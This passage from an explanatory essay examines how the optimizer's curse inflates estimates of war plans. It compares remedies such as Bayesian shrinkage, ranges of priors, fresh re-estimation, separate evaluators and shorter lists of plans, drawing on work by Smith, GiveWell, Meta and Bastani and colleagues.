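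Suppose an agent does this, taking both the mean and the spread of its prior from wars fought by agents who took their estimates at face value. Its prior has a mean of −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.79. It fights in 21 percent of crises, almost as often as if it had made no correction. It expects +0.31 from these wars and gets −0.03. The agent has followed the formula correctly, but its prior describes wars that somebody had already chosen to fight, and the war it is considering hasn't been through that selection.

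A better prior would include the crises that ended peacefully, just as Zhu and colleagues included the prompts that the company had rejected. But the company had tested those prompts, whereas nobody knows what a war that never happened would have been worth. A historian could try to estimate this from the wars that did happen, but the prior would then be only as reliable as the historian's assumptions about how leaders chose which wars to fight.

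### Can a precise prior hide ignorance?

Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), a post by former GiveWell research analyst Chris Smith, makes a broader objection. Smith accepts that shrinkage may work very well for an organization with plenty of data on both its past estimates and the actual results, but he objects to people recommending it where no such data exist. He calls this a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for answering a hard problem with a simple solution that depends on something we don't usually have.

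Smith thinks being ignorant is different from having a probability distribution. As an example, he tries to guess the chance that someone will develop whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) in his lifetime. He first thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. In a calculation, that number would count the same way as the odds of a coin toss, although he could easily have written down one ten times larger.

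One answer is that an agent can't avoid the problem by refusing to choose a prior. As the prior gets wider, the weight on the estimate approaches one. Someone who takes an estimate of war at face value is therefore acting as if they had an infinitely wide prior, which is much harder to defend than a rough guess. This is a good reply to anyone who treats ignorance as a reason to leave the estimates alone, but it doesn't answer Smith, who wants people to distrust their models, compare several of them and test them where they can.

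Another answer is to use a range of priors. Suppose the agent in the example is confident that the average war is worth −1 but thinks the standard deviation could be anything from 0.7 to 2. If its estimate is above about 2, it should fight under all of these priors, and if the estimate is below 0.25, it should settle under all of them. The estimate falls in between in only 17 percent of crises. In those crises, the decision depends on the standard deviation, which the agent doesn't know, and a single precise prior would hide this. The calculation is fully Bayesian, but it does much of what Smith recommends.

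Comparing plans across several models also creates a selection problem. If a staff scores fifty plans with five models and picks the plan that looks good in the most models, the chosen plan will tend to be one that several models happened to overrate.

A crude correction can also help when the agent knows only which estimates are much noisier. *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026) gives a simulated example with charities. The speculative options are just as good on average as the well-studied ones, but the errors in their estimates are four times as large. A donor who picks the highest estimate chooses a speculative option 93 percent of the time, and that choice is usually wrong. Ignoring the speculative options nearly doubles the average number of lives saved. A government could similarly refuse to consider war plans that rest on guesswork, though it would then miss the occasional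 good one.

GiveWell, Smith's former employer, multiplies its estimates for deworming programs by 0.13 because it doubts that the main evidence would replicate. But *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* says that GiveWell doesn't know whether its adjustments for the optimizer's curse are correct. To find out, it would have to compare its best guesses with true values that it usually can't observe. It plans to rely more on evidence from outside its models, such as expert opinion and track records.

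### When the estimate is extreme

The shrinkage formula assumes that errors follow a bell curve, on which very large errors almost never happen. But real staffs sometimes make huge mistakes, such as overlooking an ally that will join the enemy, so their errors have what statisticians call thick tails.

Suppose the noise is usually 1, but in one case in twenty the staff have missed something important and the noise is 10. The prior is the correct one from the earlier example.

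| Estimate of war | Corrected value if the noise is always 1 | Corrected value with occasional huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| +2 | +0.50 | +0.41 |
| +3 | +1.00 | +0.47 |
| +4 | +1.50 | −0.39 |
| +6 | +2.50 | −0.93 |

The agent should fight if the estimate is +3 but not if it is +6. Wars that are truly worth 6 are extremely rare, so when the staff report one, they have almost certainly made one of their huge mistakes. The chance of a huge mistake is already 77 percent at an estimate of +4. The case for war under the standard formula would be strongest in exactly these cases.

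But true payoffs can have thick tails too, meaning that a few wars really are worth far more than the rest. In that case, a very high estimate may well be right, and shrinking it by the usual proportion would mean passing up the best opportunities.

Mudd and colleagues at Meta developed the hybrid method for this second situation. In the standard formula, the prior variance τ² is the same for every experiment. The hybrid method replaces it with (V² + τ²)/4, where V is the estimate and the prior mean is zero, so a more extreme estimate gets more weight. If τ and σ are both 1, standard shrinkage turns estimates of 2 and 10 into 1 and 5, while the hybrid method turns them into 1.1 and 9.6.

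Mudd and colleagues found that standard shrinkage could do worse than no correction in simulations where the true effects had very thick tails. The hybrid method did better than no correction however thick the tails were, but standard shrinkage was best when the prior was exactly right. On Meta's real experiments, the hybrid method cut the average error by 21 percent instead of 12.

An agent that used the hybrid method on the war in the table would trust the estimate of +6 almost completely, which would be a serious mistake. It can't tell from one estimate per war whether extreme values come from the wars themselves or from the staff's errors. Meta could tell because it ran each of its product experiments twice, but a government can't repeat a war.

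### Opponents who deceive and adapt

Shrinkage treats errors as accidents. In a conflict, the enemy causes some of them on purpose, and it may choose which plan they affect.

Suppose an attacker is comparing ten sectors of a front. In nine of them an attack is worth 0, and the noise is 1. The enemy has hidden a strong force in the tenth, so an attack there is worth −3, but it has arranged for the sector to look weakly defended, and the attacker's estimates for it average +2. The attacker will pick the trap about two times in three, although a random choice would find it only one time in ten. Standard shrinkage doesn't help the attacker to choose another sector. It treats all ten estimates as equally noisy, so it leaves them in the same order. (The numbers are invented.)

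An enemy that wants to avoid war will instead try to look stronger than it is. If it succeeds, the staff's estimates will be too low before any selection takes place. An agent that then shrinks them towards a low prior mean could reject wars that were worth fighting.

The enemy can also react after the agent has chosen. If enemy spies discover the plan half the time, and the enemy then moves troops in a way that reduces the plan's value by 2, the chosen plan loses 1 on average and the rejected plans lose nothing. A staff that checked its estimates against the enemy's current positions would find no errors.

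The best reply to this objection is that a good estimate should already include the enemy's response. A staff can score each plan against the strongest countermove it can find, as Vidra and colleagues did, and treat suspiciously weak defenses as possible bait. It can also choose at random among the best few plans. An attacker who picked one of the top three sectors with equal probability would fall into the trap at most a third of the time, and the enemy would find it harder to guess where to put its reserves. The drawback is that when there is no trap, the attacker will often use its second or third choice. The staff can't use either method to work out how large an error a clever enemy could cause, so it still doesn't know how much to shrink its estimates.

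### Correcting alone

Even an accurate correction might be a disadvantage if the other side doesn't make one. Suppose two evenly matched countries dispute a prize worth 1, and war costs each of them 0.1, so fighting is really worth 0.4 to each. (These figures are also invented.) A country that doesn't correct its estimate thinks it has a 65 percent chance of winning, so it won't accept less than 0.55. If the two countries can agree on terms, they settle at the midpoint of the range both would accept. The table shows what the first country gets.

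| | Opponent corrects | Opponent doesn't correct |
|---|---|---|
| First country corrects | 0.500 | 0.425 |
| First country doesn't correct | 0.575 | 0.400 |

If neither country corrects its overoptimism, their demands add up to 1.10 and they fight. If only one corrects, it avoids this war and gains a little, but its opponent gets 0.575 and most of the benefit of avoiding the war. A country whose opponent corrects does better by staying overoptimistic.

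If countries copied whichever approach was doing better, the mix would settle where about three quarters of them did not correct their estimates, because both approaches would then do equally well. In 56 percent of disputes, neither country would have corrected, and the two would fight. The simulation in which overconfident states prevail reaches a similar result in a different way.

The objection is right about the bargaining, but it doesn't show that a country should believe its inflated estimate. The overoptimistic country gets 0.575 because the opponent believes it would otherwise fight. A government could keep an accurate estimate for its own use and still hold out for more than the minimum it would accept. That is hard to do convincingly if the opponent knows how the government makes its decisions, and two governments that both try it may end up at war anyway. In the table, a country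 still does better by correcting its estimate when the opponent is already committed to an unrealistic demand, since it gets 0.425 instead of 0.400.

### Scoring the chosen plan again

An agent that doesn't trust its prior can do without one by collecting fresh evidence on the plan it has chosen. If the errors in the new estimate are independent of the old ones, they are also independent of the plan's first-place ranking, so the new estimate is right on average.

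In an earlier example, a staff compared ten war plans that were all worse than settling by 1, and the best-looking plan looked better than settling 82 percent of the time. Suppose the leader orders a second estimate of that plan from fresh evidence, also with a noise of 1, and fights only if both estimates favor war. This prevents most of the bad wars, since the leader now fights in only 13 percent of crises. But the wars that remain will still be disappointing. The leader fights only when the second estimate also favors war, and in those cases it is too high. Judging by the second estimate alone, the leader will expect about +0.53 from these wars and will get −1.

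Gathering new evidence takes time, which the enemy can use to prepare. A staff that can't wait could instead split its existing evidence, choosing a plan with one half and scoring it with the other. This makes the choice less reliable. If one of two plans is better by 1 and the noise in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, a staff that uses all its evidence picks the worse plan 24 percent of the time. With half the evidence, that rises to 31 percent.

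Berman and colleagues show why no single method is best for every purpose. They distinguish an estimate's error about the chosen plan from its error about the best plan available. Suppose the chosen plan has an estimate of 3 and a true value of 1, and the best plan is worth 2. The estimate is 2 too high for the chosen plan and 1 too high for the best plan. The difference between these errors is always the regret, which here is 1. A method that reduces one of these three quantities can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

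The methods were compared in simulated experiments with two treatments. Cross-fitting uses one half of the data to choose the winner and the other half to score it, then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. Bootstrap methods resample the data many times to estimate how much selection inflates the winner's score.

| Aim | Treatments equally good | Small or moderate difference | Large difference |
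|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased forecast for the chosen treatment | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | No correction |
| Unbiased estimate of the best treatment's value | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
| Choosing the best treatment | Doesn't matter | No correction | No correction |

They also ran a simulation based on data from Optimizely, a company that runs tests for websites. The simulation had up to ten treatments, and 82 percent of treatments had no effect. Bayesian shrinkage gave the smallest squared errors when there were few treatments, but bootstrap methods had smaller errors than shrinkage when there were more.

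A government deciding whether to fight needs an accurate forecast of its best plan, because it will compare that forecast with the settlement. A government already at war that only has to pick a plan cares mainly about regret. These rankings may not hold for war plans, because website visitors, unlike an enemy, don't hide their intentions or fight back.

Splitting the evidence also takes computing time, as Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) explain in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*. They simulated an investor choosing a portfolio of 40 assets from 100 observations. The uncorrected estimates were too optimistic, but dividing the data into five parts and leaving out one part at a time made them too pessimistic, because each trial portfolio used less data than the real one. Leaving out a single observation at a time was more accurate, but it meant solving the problem 100 times. Their own formula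 requires solving it only once, but it needs a mathematical description of the goal and of how the data lead to a decision, which a general staff is unlikely to have.

### Asking a separate evaluator

A leader could ask a second team, which had no part in choosing the plan, to estimate its value again. This helps less the more the two teams make the same mistakes. If the first team picks the best-looking of ten equally good plans, its estimate is 1.54σ too high on average. If the second team's errors are unrelated to the first team's, its estimate will be right on average. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the second estimate will still be 0.77σ too high on average.

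Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that even a separate evaluator with new data can share the bias. They looked at 55 papers from the journal Management Science that used data to improve a decision and then reported how large the improvement would be. In 53 of them, the researchers judged the new decision by a model's predictions instead of real outcomes, and in 35 they used the same model that had recommended it.

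One of their examples can be recast as a military problem. Suppose the result of an attack rises steadily from 0 to 100 as a country commits up to 99 percent of its army. Beyond that point nobody is left to guard the supply lines, and the result falls quickly to 0. An analyst fits a straight line to a huge amount of data on attacks of every size. The line is typically wrong by only about 6 points, so it looks very accurate. But it leads the analyst to recommend committing the whole army and to predict a result of 99.5, when the true result is 0. A second analyst who fits a straight line to new data will get the same line and approve the plan.

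In another example, shrinkage itself causes the problem. A personal characteristic helps refugees to find work equally in two cities, but almost all the data come from one of them, so the model can't separate an effect common to both cities from one specific to that city. Because the method shrinks both possible effects towards zero, it attributes part of the benefit to each, and so predicts gains from sending different people to different cities. If one standard deviation of the characteristic raises the outcome by 1, the predicted gain is 0.2 and the real gain is zero. A second model fitted to fresh data divides the effect in the same way.

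Bastani and colleagues then simulated refugee placement in 43 American locations and set up the simulation so that no way of assigning people could raise the expected employment rate. The models still predicted gains of around 60 percent. Published studies of real refugee placement had reported gains of 22 to 75 percent. But after Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the original teams used a method that doesn't rely on a model's predictions and confirmed that there were gains.

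That method uses only past cases in which the actual decision matched the recommended one, and gives more weight to matches that were less likely. It is unbiased if people made the past decisions at random with known probabilities. With 43 locations there are few matches, so the results are very noisy. The method would be useless for deciding whether to go to war, because governments don't start wars at random.

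A second team is therefore most useful if it works from different intelligence and assumptions, not just a new sample of the same kind of data. This is expensive, and more people will know the plan. A team whose job is to find faults may also be too pessimistic, and the leader would then have to correct its estimates too.

### Comparing fewer plans

The easiest remedy is to have the staff compare fewer plans. This makes it less likely that an error will make one of them look much better than it is, but more likely that the staff will miss a good plan. In the earlier example where every plan was worse than settling, cutting the list from ten plans to three roughly halved the number of wars fought by a leader who took the estimates at face value.

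When some plans were better than others, the same cut lowered the true value of the best-looking plan by 0.49 with a noise of 1, but by only 0.22 with a noise of 3. A limit therefore reduces true value less when the estimates are poor.

A leader who shrinks the estimates with the right prior has no such reason to limit the list. An extra plan either has a higher corrected value than the others or makes no difference, so the only drawback is the staff time it takes. If the prior is too wide, each extra plan adds some optimism that the correction doesn't remove, and a limit may be useful again.
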